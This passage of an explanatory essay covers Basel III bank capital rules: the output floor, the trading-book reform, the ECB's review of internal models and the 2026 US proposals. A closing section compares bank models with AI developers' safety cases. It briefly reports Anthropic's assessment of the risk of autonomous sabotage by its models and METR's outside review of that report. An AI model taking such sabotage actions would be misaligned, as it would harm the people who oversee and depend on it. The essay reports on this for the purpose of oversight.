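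The minimum values for PD and LGD had a much smaller effect. Basel II already had a minimum PD of 0.03%. Raising it to 0.05% lifts the lowest possible risk weight on an unsecured company loan under foundation IRB from about 14% to 20%, if LGD stays at its old value. In the German loan register, borrowers with reported PDs of up to 0.1% had defaulted almost ten times as often as predicted, but the new minimum would have raised those PDs by at most two-thirds.

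The minimums for mortgages are weaker still, and the 5% minimum LGD is lower than the temporary 10% minimum in Basel II. A mortgage at the minimums, with a PD of 0.05% and an LGD of 5%, has a risk weight of about 0.7%, so a loan of 100,000 would need only 55 of capital. Few banks would claim estimates that low for a whole portfolio, but the minimums restrain mortgage models so little that any serious restraint has to come from the output floor.

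The agreement also ended the use of models for operational risk. Much of this risk consisted of fines for misconduct, which are hard to predict from a bank's past losses. A single formula replaced the four existing methods. It combined a measure of the bank's income with its operational losses over the previous ten years.

Some of the other changes reduced requirements. The Committee dropped the scaling factor of 1.06, which cut RWA under the IRB formula by almost 6%. It had said throughout that it did not want to raise overall capital requirements significantly. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Reforms to the Basel III Capital Framework* (2018) forecast little change in overall requirements but cited a European estimate that large European banks would need another €37 billion.

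### Trading models after VaR

The Committee had already agreed a separate reform of trading models, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, in January 2016, and it revised the details in January 2019. The reform replaced value at risk (VaR) with expected shortfall, defined here as the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. With 250 days of results, that is roughly the average of the six worst days.

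This addresses VaR's blindness to rare disasters. If two banks each lose 10 million on an ordinary bad day, their VaR is the same even if one loses 12 million on its worst day in a hundred and the other 500 million. The worst 2.5% of days consists of the disasters (1%) and some ordinary bad days (1.5%), so the two expected shortfalls are:

- first bank: (1 × 12 + 1.5 × 10) ÷ 2.5 = 10.8 million
- second bank: (1 × 500 + 1.5 × 10) ÷ 2.5 = 206 million

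If trading results follow a bell curve, expected shortfall at 97.5% is almost the same as VaR at 99%. Switching from VaR to expected shortfall therefore makes little difference for ordinary positions but a large difference for those with rare, very large losses. But expected shortfall will also be too low if the bank's price history contains no day with such a loss and its model does not otherwise allow for one.

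Banks have to calibrate the new measure to a year of market stress, so a calm year no longer lowers the requirement as it did under the 1996 rule. They also have to assume that less liquid positions take longer to sell, from ten trading days for shares in large companies up to 120 for the least liquid types of credit. By the square-root rule, a 120-day loss is about 3.5 times a ten-day loss. In exchange, the Committee cut the minimum multiplier from three to 1.5.

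It also reopened the 1990s dispute over correlations. Half of the expected-shortfall requirement now uses the bank's own estimate of how interest rates, shares, currencies and other prices move together, and the other half adds up the separate figures for each, as if the worst losses all came at once. Averaging BankAmerica's two VaR figures for 1996, $18 million and $42 million, would have given $30 million.

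Approval became narrower too. A bank now needs permission to use its model for each trading desk, such as the one that trades government bonds, and the desk has to keep passing two tests:

- **Backtesting.** The desk may have no more than 12 losses in a year that exceed its 99% VaR, and no more than 30 that exceed its 97.5% VaR.
- **Profit and loss attribution.** The bank compares the daily gains and losses that its risk model produces with those from the system it uses to value its trades. A large gap suggests that the risk model leaves something out.

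A desk that fails moves to the standardised approach, while the bank's other desks can keep their models. The backtest still uses VaR because counting how often losses exceed a threshold is simple, whereas checking an average of rare losses takes more data. The backtest is also lenient. If exceptions are independent, a model that averages ten exceptions a year at the 99% level, four times as many as it should, would stay within the limit of 12 about 80% of the time.

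The reform also dealt with prices that banks could rarely observe. A model might depend, for example, on the cost of insuring a particular company's debt, although almost nobody trades that insurance. Under the 2019 version, a bank can include such a factor in its expected shortfall only if it has at least 100 real prices in a year, or 24 with at least four in every 90-day period. For any other factor, it has to calculate the loss in a stress scenario and hold extra capital, mostly without a reduction for diversification.

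All securitisations moved to the standardised approach, so UBS could not have used a model to set the capital requirement for its super senior slices under these rules. The Committee estimated that the 2019 version would raise market risk requirements by about 22% on average from their Basel 2.5 level, compared with 40% for the 2016 version.

### How the output floor works

Under the output floor, a bank calculates its total RWA twice, once with its approved models and once with only the standardised approaches. It then uses the higher of the first total and 72.5% of the second. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* gives this example, except for the last row, which adds an 8% capital requirement.

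| | With the bank's models | Standardised approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, class A | 45 | 80 |
| Loans, class B | 5 | 32 |
| Loans, class C (no model) | 12 | 12 |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk (no model) | 12 | 12 |
| Total RWA | 76 | 140 |
| Capital at 8% | 6.08 | 11.20 |

The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. Since this is more than 76, the bank has to use 101.5 and hold capital of 8.12. Its requirement rises by a third but is still 3.08 lower than it would be using the full standardised amount. At 70% the requirement would have been 7.84, and at 75% it would have been 8.40. The Europeans and Americans had argued for months over this difference of 0.56.

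The floor applies to total RWA, so it does not correct the figure for each portfolio. The model in the example gives class B an RWA of only 5, less than a sixth of the standardised figure. If it had given class A 71 instead of 45, the total would have been 102 and the floor would have had no effect, however wrong the class B figure was. In 2016 the Committee had considered separate floors for different kinds of loan.

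Regulators originally planned to introduce the floor at 50% in 2022 and raise it to 72.5% by 2027, but they later delayed it. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, an article on Risk.net, cites Committee figures suggesting that the floor would set capital requirements for almost a quarter of banks by 2028. Villeroy de Galhau had feared a much higher share, half, but he was talking about international banks and a floor of 75%.

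### Does the floor reward riskier lending?

When the floor is binding, the model no longer affects how much capital a new loan needs. Take a mortgage of 100 with a modelled weight of 15% and a standardised weight of 35%:

- If the floor is not binding, the mortgage adds 15 to RWA and needs capital of 1.20.
- If the floor is binding, it adds 72.5% of 35, or about 25, and needs capital of 2.03.

If the model had given the mortgage a weight of 5% instead, the result with the floor applied would be the same. The floor is therefore useful when the model underestimates the risk. But if the mortgage really is that safe, the bank has a reason to sell it to a lender that is not bound by the floor, or to make a riskier loan in the same standardised class.

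Loans to companies show the second temptation. Suppose the bank in the Committee's example lends to unrated companies with a standardised weight of 100%. Its model gives a weight of 30% to a company with a PD of 0.1% and 115% to one with a PD of 2%. With the floor binding, a loan of 100 to either company adds 72.5 to RWA, although the riskier one pays more interest. The bank could replace safe loans worth 30 with risky ones without changing its capital requirement, because its modelled RWA would rise from 76 only to the floor of 101.5.

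Basel I had created the same incentive, and Carr (2016), an official at the Institute of International Finance, warned against bringing it back. He also cited research by the rating agency Moody's, which found that capital relative to RWA predicted bank failures better than an unweighted leverage measure. This finding supports keeping risk weights, but it doesn't show whether banks should estimate them.

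The incentive is weaker than it was under Basel I. If a bank keeps swapping safe loans for risky ones, its modelled capital requirement eventually rises above the floor, and the model then determines how much capital each further loan requires. The 2017 agreement also made the standardised weights more finely graded. An ordinary home loan is weighted at 20% if it is no more than half the property's value and at 70% if it exceeds the property's value. The Dutch bank ING pointed out that the new table lowered mortgage weights on average, which also lowers the floor.

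The floor's effect on modelling is harder to judge. A bank whose modelled capital requirement is well below the floor gets no capital relief from improving its models, and good models are expensive. It still needs to know which borrowers are risky to set interest rates, but Basel II had relied on lower capital requirements to help pay for better systems. In 2016 the Committee worried that high minimums might discourage banks from adopting IRB and the risk management that came with it.

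The same bank also gains nothing from a model that understates risk. A floor cannot remove the reward for understating risk without also removing the reward for accurately measuring low risk, because both produce low figures. Regulators would have to examine the models to tell the difference.

### The European Central Bank's inspections

The European Central Bank (ECB), which had supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, began examining their internal models in 2016. National supervisors had interpreted the same rules differently, so the ECB first wrote a common guide to them. It then sent inspectors to 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. They carried out 200 investigations, of which 161 covered loan models, 31 covered trading models and 8 covered models of losses when the other party to a derivative defaults, according to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*.

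The inspectors reviewed nearly all the trading models, but only the loan models that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst. Other teams then compared the reports to make sure banks with the same fault received the same treatment.

The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) lists more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them serious. Inspectors found at least one serious problem with LGD in 95% of the investigations of retail and small-business models that covered it. For PD, the share was 67%. In about 60% of the investigations of trading models, they found serious problems with how banks calculated VaR or stressed VaR.

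The ECB's simplified examples show how a small choice of method can lower a bank's capital requirement. In one, a bank's default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3% over seven years during an economic recovery, while its number of borrowers rises from 500 to 2,400. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. Several banks had instead divided total defaults by total borrowers across all the years. This gives 2.7%, because the years with low default rates have more borrowers and so count for more.

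In another example, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005–2017 but only 0.8% over the last five years. A bank could use only those five years and meet the data requirement, even though they leave out the whole crisis. For a mortgage with an LGD of 20%, this would lower the risk weight from 34% to 22%. Some banks had also counted customers who had no loan or credit line, which lowered the measured default rate.

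Fixing a model can take more than a year, so the ECB imposed temporary limits where it thought capital was too low. Of the 253 decisions it had issued or was preparing, 74% included such a limit. Some limits raised the bank's own estimates. Where inspectors had general doubts about an LGD model but could not measure the error, they often required the bank to use at least the rulebook value from foundation IRB. In a few cases, they required a bank's RWA to be at least as high as under the standardised approach.

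These limits, together with model changes that the ECB approved during the review, raised RWA by about €275 billion, or 12% of the RWA that the inspected models covered. At a capital requirement of 8%, banks needed €22 billion more capital. The average bank's CET1 ratio fell by 0.7 percentage points.

Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) describes the €275 billion as risk that banks had undercounted, which is broadly fair but too precise. Some of the increase was a margin for uncertainty, and some of the faults came from national rules that banks had followed in good faith. But the figure leaves out most of the repairs that the ECB ordered, because the ECB could not predict their effect. It also excludes banks that improved or gave up a model before the inspectors arrived. The 12% cannot be applied to the loan models that the ECB did not inspect, since it had deliberately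 looked for weak ones.

### Inspections or a general floor

The European Banking Federation had cited the ECB's review as a reason against an output floor. The results partly support that argument, because inspectors found specific errors and could make each bank correct its own. Investigations raised RWA by a median of 10% and an average of 26%, which suggests that a few models were badly wrong. A floor would miss many such errors. If a bank's models give RWA of 110, the standardised approaches give 140 and the right figure is 125, the bank is above the floor of 101.5 and would not have to hold more capital.

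But supervisors had approved these models before the ECB found serious faults in most of those it inspected. The review took five years and came more than eight years after most large European banks had started to use IRB. It mainly checked models against the rules, and such a check cannot reveal an error that the rules allow. If no bank's records include a severe housing crash, an inspector has little evidence for challenging the models. When data were missing, the ECB itself fell back on values from the rulebook, much as the output floor does for a whole bank.

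Arnal and Lannoo conclude that the floor is a necessary complement to inspections because large differences between banks remained after the review. This is the better reading of the evidence, though these differences alone do not show which banks are wrong. A floor also protects creditors in countries whose supervisors lack the staff or legal powers to repeat the ECB's work. Its cost falls on banks whose loans really are safe, and the review confirmed that many models could stay in use once banks had corrected them.

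The two checks affect different banks. If the ECB raised the modelled parts of the Committee's example by 12%, the bank's total RWA would rise from 76 to about 82, but the floor would still be 101.5, so the bank would need no more capital. At a bank whose RWA were already above the floor, the same correction would raise the requirement immediately, and an inspection might be the only way to discover that the correction was needed.

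## 2020–2026: Delays, national differences and partial loosening

The 2017 agreement did not bind banks until each country wrote it into its own rules. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Basel Committee's oversight body postponed the start by a year, to January 2023, and the full output floor to 2028. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all missed the new date. By early December 2026, the EU was applying most of the agreement with large temporary exceptions, and Britain was weeks away from starting. American regulators were about to vote on rules that would end internal models for loans but still require less capital than before.

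### Europe's floor and its exceptions

The EU's revised capital regulation took effect in January 2025. Its output floor began at 50% and rises each year to 72.5% in 2030. The floor also depends on the standardised RWA it applies to, and EU lawmakers reduced that figure for two kinds of lending that are very important to European banks. Both reductions run until the end of 2032, and lawmakers can extend the one for mortgages.

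The first covers companies without an agency rating, a group that includes most European companies. Such a company normally has a risk weight of 100% in the floor calculation, but the weight falls to 65% if the bank estimates the company's probability of default (PD) at 0.5% or less. The floor, which is meant to limit the effect of banks' estimates, therefore depends partly on one of them.

The second lets national authorities approve lower weights for home mortgages if past losses have been small. Take a loan of 80,000 on a house worth 100,000:

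| | Normal weight | RWA | Weight under the exception | RWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 55,000 of the loan | 20% | 11,000 | 10% | 5,500 |
| Remaining 25,000 | 75% | 18,750 | 45% | 11,250 |
| Total | | 29,750 | | 16,750 |
| 72.5% of the total | | 21,600 | | 12,100 |

If a bank's model gives this mortgage a risk weight of 15%, its modelled RWA is 12,000. If the bank made only such loans, the normal floor would raise its capital requirement by 80%, compared with about 1% under the exception.

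The European Commission twice delayed the start of the new trading rules in the EU, now due in January 2027, because it was unclear when or whether the United States would adopt them. In June 2026 it followed with measures that ease these rules, and in July it promised proposals on the output floor.

Britain made fewer exceptions but waited longer. Its rules take effect on 1 January 2027, except those for internal models of trading risk, which start a year later. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm announced the last general postponement in January 2025, it also cited uncertainty about American plans.

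### The American proposals of 2023 and 2024

US regulators published their first version in July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It covered all banks with at least $100 billion of assets and would have ended internal models for loans and operational risk. Officials estimated that it would raise the affected banks' CET1 requirements by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026) gives 20%, which presumably refers to the biggest banks.

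The plan met what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls "significant backlash", including Senator Scott's complaint about capital "on the sidelines". In September 2024 Michael Barr, then head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, outlined a softer version that would have raised requirements by 9% for the G-SIBs, the eight American banks whose failure regulators consider most dangerous to the world's financial system. The agencies never formally issued it. In 2025, under a new administration, Michelle Bowman took over Barr's supervisory role, while Barr stayed on the Board as a governor.

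On 19 March 2026 the agencies replaced the 2023 plan with three proposals. The first would apply the Basel agreement to the largest and most international banks. The second would revise the standardised approach for other banks, and the third would change the extra capital that G-SIBs must hold because of their size and connections. The Federal Reserve Board voted six to one to publish the proposals, with Barr dissenting.

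No final rule had appeared by 6 December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finish shortly, and the Board then scheduled its vote for 10 December, as Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*. The details below therefore come from the March proposals, and the final rules may differ.

### Where the proposals keep banks' own judgement

The March proposals would replace the largest American banks' two capital calculations, one with their own models and one with the standard weights, with a single one:

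| Risk | Source of the estimate under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Loans | The rulebook, except that the bank decides which companies are investment grade |
| Operational losses | A formula based on the bank's income and expenses |
| Trading losses | The bank's model, for desks with approval, or the rulebook |

According to *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), a guide to the proposals by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the exception for loans would give a company a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's internal ratings place it at investment grade, the safer part of the rating scale. The bank's rating system would have to meet set validation standards. A loan of 100 million to such a company would need capital of 5.2 million at the 8% minimum, compared with 8 million for a riskier borrower.

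American regulators have few alternatives to relying on banks' own judgement of which companies are safe, because US law since the crisis has barred them from using rating agencies' grades in capital rules. The Basel agreement allowed for this but limited the 65% weight to companies with securities listed on an exchange, which gives supervisors some public information to check a bank's rating against. The proposal drops the listing requirement. Federal Reserve staff said this would help small businesses, few of which are listed.

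This is a much narrower power than banks had under IRB. Because no company's risk weight could fall below 65%, a bank would gain nothing by cutting a safe company's PD from 0.10% to 0.05%, the kind of understatement that saved the most capital in Germany. It would gain only by moving a borrower from just below investment grade to just above it, which would cut the capital requirement for that borrower by 35%. Supervisors would therefore at least know which ratings to examine first.

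The agencies also used the 65% figure to set a weight for smaller banks, which would not have to sort their borrowers. They calculated that company loans would have an average weight of 85% if loans to investment-grade borrowers were weighted at 65%. This implies that about 43% of the lending was to such borrowers. The agencies then added ten percentage points for operational risk and proposed 95%.

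The formula for operational risk omits the separate multiplier for a bank's past losses that the 2023 plan had included. It also sets the amount for investment management and similar services 70% below the Basel standard, on the grounds that such work has caused few losses.

### A cap where Basel has a floor

Internal models survive most fully in trading. The proposal adopts expected shortfall and the two desk-level tests from the Basel reform, but a desk that fails the profit and loss attribution test would face no automatic penalty for the first three years. The proposal would also raise the threshold for applying the market risk rules from $1 billion of trading positions, the figure US regulators chose in 1996, to $5 billion.

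In his dissent, Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, objected that the proposal rejects the Basel output floor "entirely" and uses the standardised result as a cap on the market risk requirement. Suppose the standardised approach gives a bank market risk RWA of 4 billion:

| Result of the bank's model | RWA with the cap |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2 billion |
| 3 billion | 3 billion |
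| 6 billion | 4 billion |

A bank's internal model can lower its capital requirement but can't raise it above the standardised amount. This reverses the current American approach, which applies the stricter of two calculations, and gives banks no reason to keep a model that shows unusually high risk.

The missing floor probably matters less than the cap. Basel's floor applies to a bank's total RWA, and an American bank would use models only for trading. If those models halved its trading RWA, a 72.5% floor would affect the bank only when trading made up more than 55% of its standardised RWA, which is true of few banks. Barr's stronger point is that he expects other countries to follow the American example, and European banks still model most of their loans.

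He also listed smaller concessions. The proposal would reduce the extra capital for risks with too few observable prices, and it would give all securitisations a lighter treatment that Basel reserves for simple and transparent ones. Sullivan & Cromwell add that the lowest risk weight on a securitisation would fall from 20% to 15%.

### How much capital the changes remove

Three sets of changes overlap, and news reports often quote one figure for all of them. The March proposals deal with risk weights and the surcharge. A separate reform changed the Federal Reserve's stress test, which estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession and uses the result to set a buffer. The Board finalized this reform on 30 September 2026. Its changes include averaging each bank's results over two years and inviting public comment on the models and scenarios every year (Campbell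 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The third change, from 2025, relaxed the leverage ratio for G-SIBs.

| Change | Estimated effect on requirements |
|---|---|
| Basel rules for the largest banks | CET1 up 1.4% |
| G-SIB surcharge | CET1 down 3.8% ($33 billion) |
| These two together | CET1 down 2.4% |
| With the stress-test reform added | CET1 down 4.8% |
| With the 2025 leverage change added, G-SIBs only | Tier 1 down 6.0% ($60 billion) |

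These are percentages of the capital required, so a bank that needed 100 would need 95.2 after a fall of 4.8%. Sullivan & Cromwell attribute a fall of 2.4% to the surcharge alone, but Barr's figure of 3.8% fits the staff's total. The stress-test estimate is for the version proposed in October 2025. The last row covers fewer banks and a broader kind of capital, so the gap between 4.8% and 6.0% does not measure the effect of the leverage change.

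The nearest equivalent to the 16% increase planned in 2023 is therefore the 1.4% in the first row. Most of the reduction since then comes from the surcharge and the stress test. The Basel rules would raise requirements for trading and operational risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff told the Board that the stress-test reform roughly cancels those increases because the stress test and the requirements had covered the same losses.

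Whether the combined reforms raise or lower capital requirements for trading depends on which risks are counted. For market risk alone, staff estimated that the reforms would reduce CET1 requirements by about 6%. They found a moderate increase after including derivatives and the operational risk that comes with trading income. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Barr used the narrow measure, and Bowman's side used the broad one.

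The leverage change works differently from the others, because a bank has to meet the higher of its leverage and risk-based requirements. The old rule required a leverage ratio of 5% at each G-SIB's parent company. The new one requires 3% plus half of the surcharge calculated by Basel's own method, or about 3.7% at the average G-SIB. For example, a bank with total exposure of 1,000 might need tier 1 capital of 52 under the risk-based rules. Reducing its leverage requirement from 50 to 37 would still leave it needing 52. But if the risk-based requirement then fell to 48, the bank would need only 48, whereas under the old leverage rule it would have needed 50.

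Barr had warned of this when he voted against the leverage change. He calculated that, because of that change, the March proposals would reduce tier 1 requirements by an extra 0.6 percentage points at the largest holding companies and 2.3 points at their insured banks. The Federal Reserve said in a release, reproduced by Markets Media, that the parent company's own requirements would generally keep the capital released at the insured banks from reaching shareholders. The change was meant to let banks own more US government bonds, which a leverage ratio treats like any other asset. In October 2026 Bowman said banks were doing so (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*).

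Requirements would also fall at smaller banks, by 3% at other banks with more than $100 billion of assets and by 7.8% at those below that size. The 3% is the net effect of lower risk weights, which reduce requirements by 6.1%, and a new obligation to deduct unrealised losses on bonds available for sale, which raises them by 3%. The deduction is a response to the bank failures of 2023, and Barr supports it. Staff told him that all the changes together would reduce tier 1 requirements across all banks by about $117 billion, a little under 6% of the capital that American banks have.

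### Who writes the estimate, and how much capital results

In the arguments over Basel II, people who distrusted banks' models usually also wanted more capital, because the models had lowered requirements. The American proposals separate the two, since regulators can stop banks from estimating their own risk and still set the risk weights, surcharge and buffers as low as they choose.

| | Who estimates the risk of loans | Limit on the result |
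|---|---|---|
| EU, since 2025 | Mostly the bank | Output floor, with temporary exceptions |
| UK, from 2027 | Mostly the bank | Output floor |
| US, as proposed | The rulebook, with the bank's rating for companies | The weights themselves |

Removing loan models is useful because banks cannot understate risk estimates they do not supply, and two banks with the same mortgage would need the same capital for it. But it does not determine how much capital a bank has. A bank with 5% less capital can absorb 5% less in losses, no matter who estimated the risk.

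American banks were also giving up less than it seems, because under the Collins Amendment their loan models could raise a requirement but not lower it below the standard one. The new rules would comply with the amendment by letting any bank, of any size, choose the large-bank method, which makes both methods "generally applicable". Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that the legal floor would in effect be the lower of the two results. Barr wanted to keep both calculations because they measure risk differently, and he thought dropping one would reduce complexity only slightly.

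### Bowman's case and Barr's dissent

Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, does not dispute that banks needed more capital after 2008, but argues that many of the requirements introduced since then are too high for low-risk activities. In her view, they have restricted credit, added costs and pushed business to less regulated companies outside banking, with no real gain in safety. She also wants to keep the Basel rules and the stress test from requiring banks to hold capital twice for the same risk.

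Bowman describes the departures from Basel as modest, with mostly small effects. She points out that the largest, ending the use of internal models for loans, leaves American banks with higher capital charges than their foreign competitors. Staff supported her account, telling the Board that the proposal as a whole was stricter than the Basel standard. She also thinks regulators should judge a requirement by whether it matches the risk in the United States, rather than by its consistency with Basel.

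Barr agrees with parts of the package, many of which he had proposed himself. But he counts more than 20 material departures from Basel that reduce requirements, and says that while each might be defensible alone, together they make the framework much weaker. He calls the reductions "unnecessary and unwise".

They disagree most clearly about the G-SIB surcharge, which accounts for the largest single cut. The surcharge depends partly on how much a bank borrows for short periods from other financial firms, the kind of funding that Northern Rock lost. The Federal Reserve had meant this borrowing to make up 20% of the score used to set the surcharge, but it has made up about 30%. The proposal would bring it back to 20%. Barr thinks this is the wrong response, because if banks rely on such funding more than the Board expected, the danger is also greater.

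He noted that short-term funding had grown from about 30% to 40% of the G-SIBs' RWA between 2016 and 2024. Staff answered that it had stayed near 20% of their total assets. Both were right, because banks added many low-risk assets after the pandemic began, so their RWA grew more slowly than their total assets. Staff had good reason to prefer total assets, since dividing by RWA lets a bank reduce its surcharge by buying riskier assets. But another governor, Philip Jefferson, asked the more important question of whether this funding had become more likely to be withdrawn in a crisis, and staff said their analysis had not covered that.

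The rest of the surcharge cut comes mainly from an adjustment for economic growth. Christopher Waller, also a governor, argued that a bank's size matters only relative to the economy, noting that Bank of America was the largest bank in the world in 1930 with assets of $6 billion. This is a good reason to link the thresholds to national income in future, but a weaker one for the one-time cut, which divides most of the factors in the calculation by 1.2. Barr objected that the Board had chosen this number to bring the American method back into line with Basel's milder one, even though the two were designed to measure different things.

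Staff said the changes could raise the probability of bank failures and financial crises by an "immaterial" amount. They said requirements would stay at least as strict as in 2019, before the pandemic, and within the range estimated to be best in academic studies. Staff did not explain why 2019 was the right comparison. When governor Stephen Miran, who wanted to go further, asked about it, a staff member said they had not aimed at any particular level.

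Barr was also concerned that the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by over 30%. If Blum was right that fixed minimums need to be higher where supervisors are less likely to catch misreporting, this is a poor time to relax the leverage ratio. The concern is weaker for loans, where banks would report fewer estimates, than for trading, where supervisors would have to approve new models for each desk.

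### Europe's banks ask for the same

European banks had warned from the start that an output floor would favour their American rivals. That argument has grown stronger as other countries have delayed or loosened the Basel rules. A French or German bank that competes with an American one for trading business can reasonably object to adopting the full rules first.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has resisted loosening the rules. In November 2022 senior officials from the ECB and the European Banking Authority publicly urged lawmakers not to add exceptions to the Basel agreement, including those for mortgages and unrated companies, because they could leave some risks without enough capital behind them. In December 2025 the ECB proposed simpler rules with fewer layers of buffers, but wanted banks to stay as resilient as they were. The strongest support for its position is that its own inspectors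 had found serious faults in most of the loan models they examined, and a bank with an exception from the floor relies more on those models.

Arnal and Lannoo see the floor as a necessary complement to those inspections. As the title of their paper suggests, they reject the idea that the Basel rules are to blame for European banks' troubles. In their view, lower risk weights would improve banks' reported ratios but not their ability to absorb losses, so relief is a doubtful way to strengthen a banking system.

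European banks say that American rules put them at a disadvantage, while American regulators say that foreign banks use much lower risk weights for several kinds of loan, and that US weights would remain above the global average even after the cuts. Both claims can be true, because the first concerns trading rules and future relief and the second concerns loans. A bank that compares the rules one part at a time can nearly always find a country where that part is lighter. The comparison of loan weights is unreliable because European banks tend to keep safe mortgages that American banks sell, and because the G-SIB surcharge raises American capital requirements without changing risk weights.

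### What drives the loosening

Competition between countries explains much of the timing. Britain and the EU both delayed their trading rules while they waited for the United States, and US regulators cite foreign risk weights as a reason for lowering their own. Regulators can act this way without believing that less capital is safer, if they fear that their banks will lose business by moving first. The Basel accords were created to prevent this, and Barr predicts a "race to the bottom" if the United States adopts its weaker version. However, the exceptions in the EU's law came earlier, so the United States would not be the first to weaken the rules.

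The movement of lending to non-banks is a more substantial argument. Much of the American mortgage business has left the banks, and Bowman and Waller want to bring some of it back. Whether this would make the system safer depends on who bears the losses. If a fund's investors cannot withdraw their money for ten years, the fund can lose money without causing a run, so moving lending there may reduce the danger. If the fund borrows from banks, much of the risk returns to them. The agencies expect more mortgages at banks, but they also expect some trading to move to non-banks because its risk weights would rise.

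Large banks have lobbied openly for looser rules, but the effect is hard to measure. After winning the withdrawal of the 2023 plan, they used the 2026 comment period to ask for further relief. BNN Bloomberg reports that they wanted less capital against trading, none against unused credit card limits, and a smaller surcharge. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, published by the largest banks' lobby group, the Financial Services Forum, calculates that the proposal would cut the average surcharge from 2.7% of RWA to 2.3%, and that the surcharge would fall to 1.7% if the Federal Reserve allowed for all economic growth since 2012.

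Volkova (2026) reports in *Clash of titans* that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America opposed the plan to stop dividing short-term funding by RWA, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have large loan books and therefore more RWA to divide by, so each pair probably favored the formula that gave it the lower surcharge.

Regulators have also become less convinced of the need for strict rules as the crisis has receded. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, opened the March 2026 meeting by saying that almost two decades had passed since the crisis and that some of the rules it produced might need recalibration (Powell (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*). Reviewing old rules is reasonable, and some of these did overlap, but long calm periods are also when losses look least likely and capital looks most wasteful. Critics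 found the same fault in VaR models in the 1990s. The bank failures of 2023 interrupted the calm only briefly. They helped produce a plan to raise capital requirements by 16%, but three years later the main part of the response left in the proposals was the deduction for losses on bonds.

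## 2024–2026: Safety arguments written by AI developers, compared with bank models

Officials face much the same problem with the companies that build the most capable AI systems as they did with large banks in the 1990s. The companies know far more about their systems than any regulator does, and the systems change too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. One proposed answer is the safety case, a structured argument in which the developer uses evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In 2024 safety cases were mostly an idea in research papers. By late 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had begun to use them, and its rival Anthropic was publishing long risk reports of a similar kind.

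### Claim, argument and evidence

Regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally told companies which design rules to follow. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push a company to work out whether its system was safe as a whole. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe how safety cases grew out of that objection. The company has to argue that the outcome is safe enough, and the reviewer assumes that it is not until the argument convinces. Buhl and colleagues sketch what such a document might contain for a widely available AI model:

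| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and a second AI system flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Claim | The chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million a year |
| Argument | The model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it crosses none of the "red lines" that experts have drawn for dangerous abilities |
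| Evidence | A record of how the experts chose the red lines, test results, a report by outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise its abilities |

The claim holds only if the experts drew the lines in the right places, the tests brought out everything the model can do, and a model below every line really cannot cause a disaster. Writing the argument down lets other people challenge each of these assumptions. In the sketch, the developer also allows a margin for expected improvements, such as a year of better prompting and software tools, and must write a new case once improvements have used up that margin.

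The figure of one in ten million is ten thousand times stricter than the once-in-a-thousand-years standard in the IRB formula. Buhl and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, and no test could confirm it directly. It would take about 30 million years without such an event to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. The figure's credibility would therefore depend almost entirely on the quality of the argument for it.

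AI developers mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. In 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models as very low but not negligible. It argued that they "do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions" that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has become the most prominent outside reviewer of these reports.

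### Why let the developer write it

The reasons are similar to those supervisors gave for Basel II. Buhl and colleagues think regulators would struggle to specify adequate safety practices for systems that are new, complex and poorly understood, and that any rules they wrote could go out of date and lock in bad practice. Developers have more information, staff and money than regulators, so it is more efficient to make developers find the right methods. A fixed rule also gives a company no reason to invent better safeguards than the rule requires.

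Buhl and colleagues also describe disadvantages of safety cases. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders may find it harder to check than compliance with a rule. Two reviewers may judge the same case differently. Companies may get a weak case past a reviewer, just as they can exploit loopholes in rules, and officials who never have to write rules may not develop their own expertise. Buhl and colleagues don't settle which approach is more vulnerable to gaming or regulatory capture, but they conclude that safety cases are worthwhile for the highest-risk systems.

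There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in the industries that already use them. Most people who work with safety cases think they prevent accidents, while critics say they give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write or review.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) separates the question of how specific a requirement should be from the question of who should specify it. It applies both questions to nine safety practices, including testing models and protecting them from theft. The distinction is also useful for understanding Basel II, because regulators fixed the IRB formula in great detail but left banks to supply the most important inputs.

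A safety case leaves even more to the company, which chooses both the evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the conclusion. In this respect it is closer to the full credit models that the Basel Committee rejected for loans than to IRB.

### Who writes and checks these arguments now

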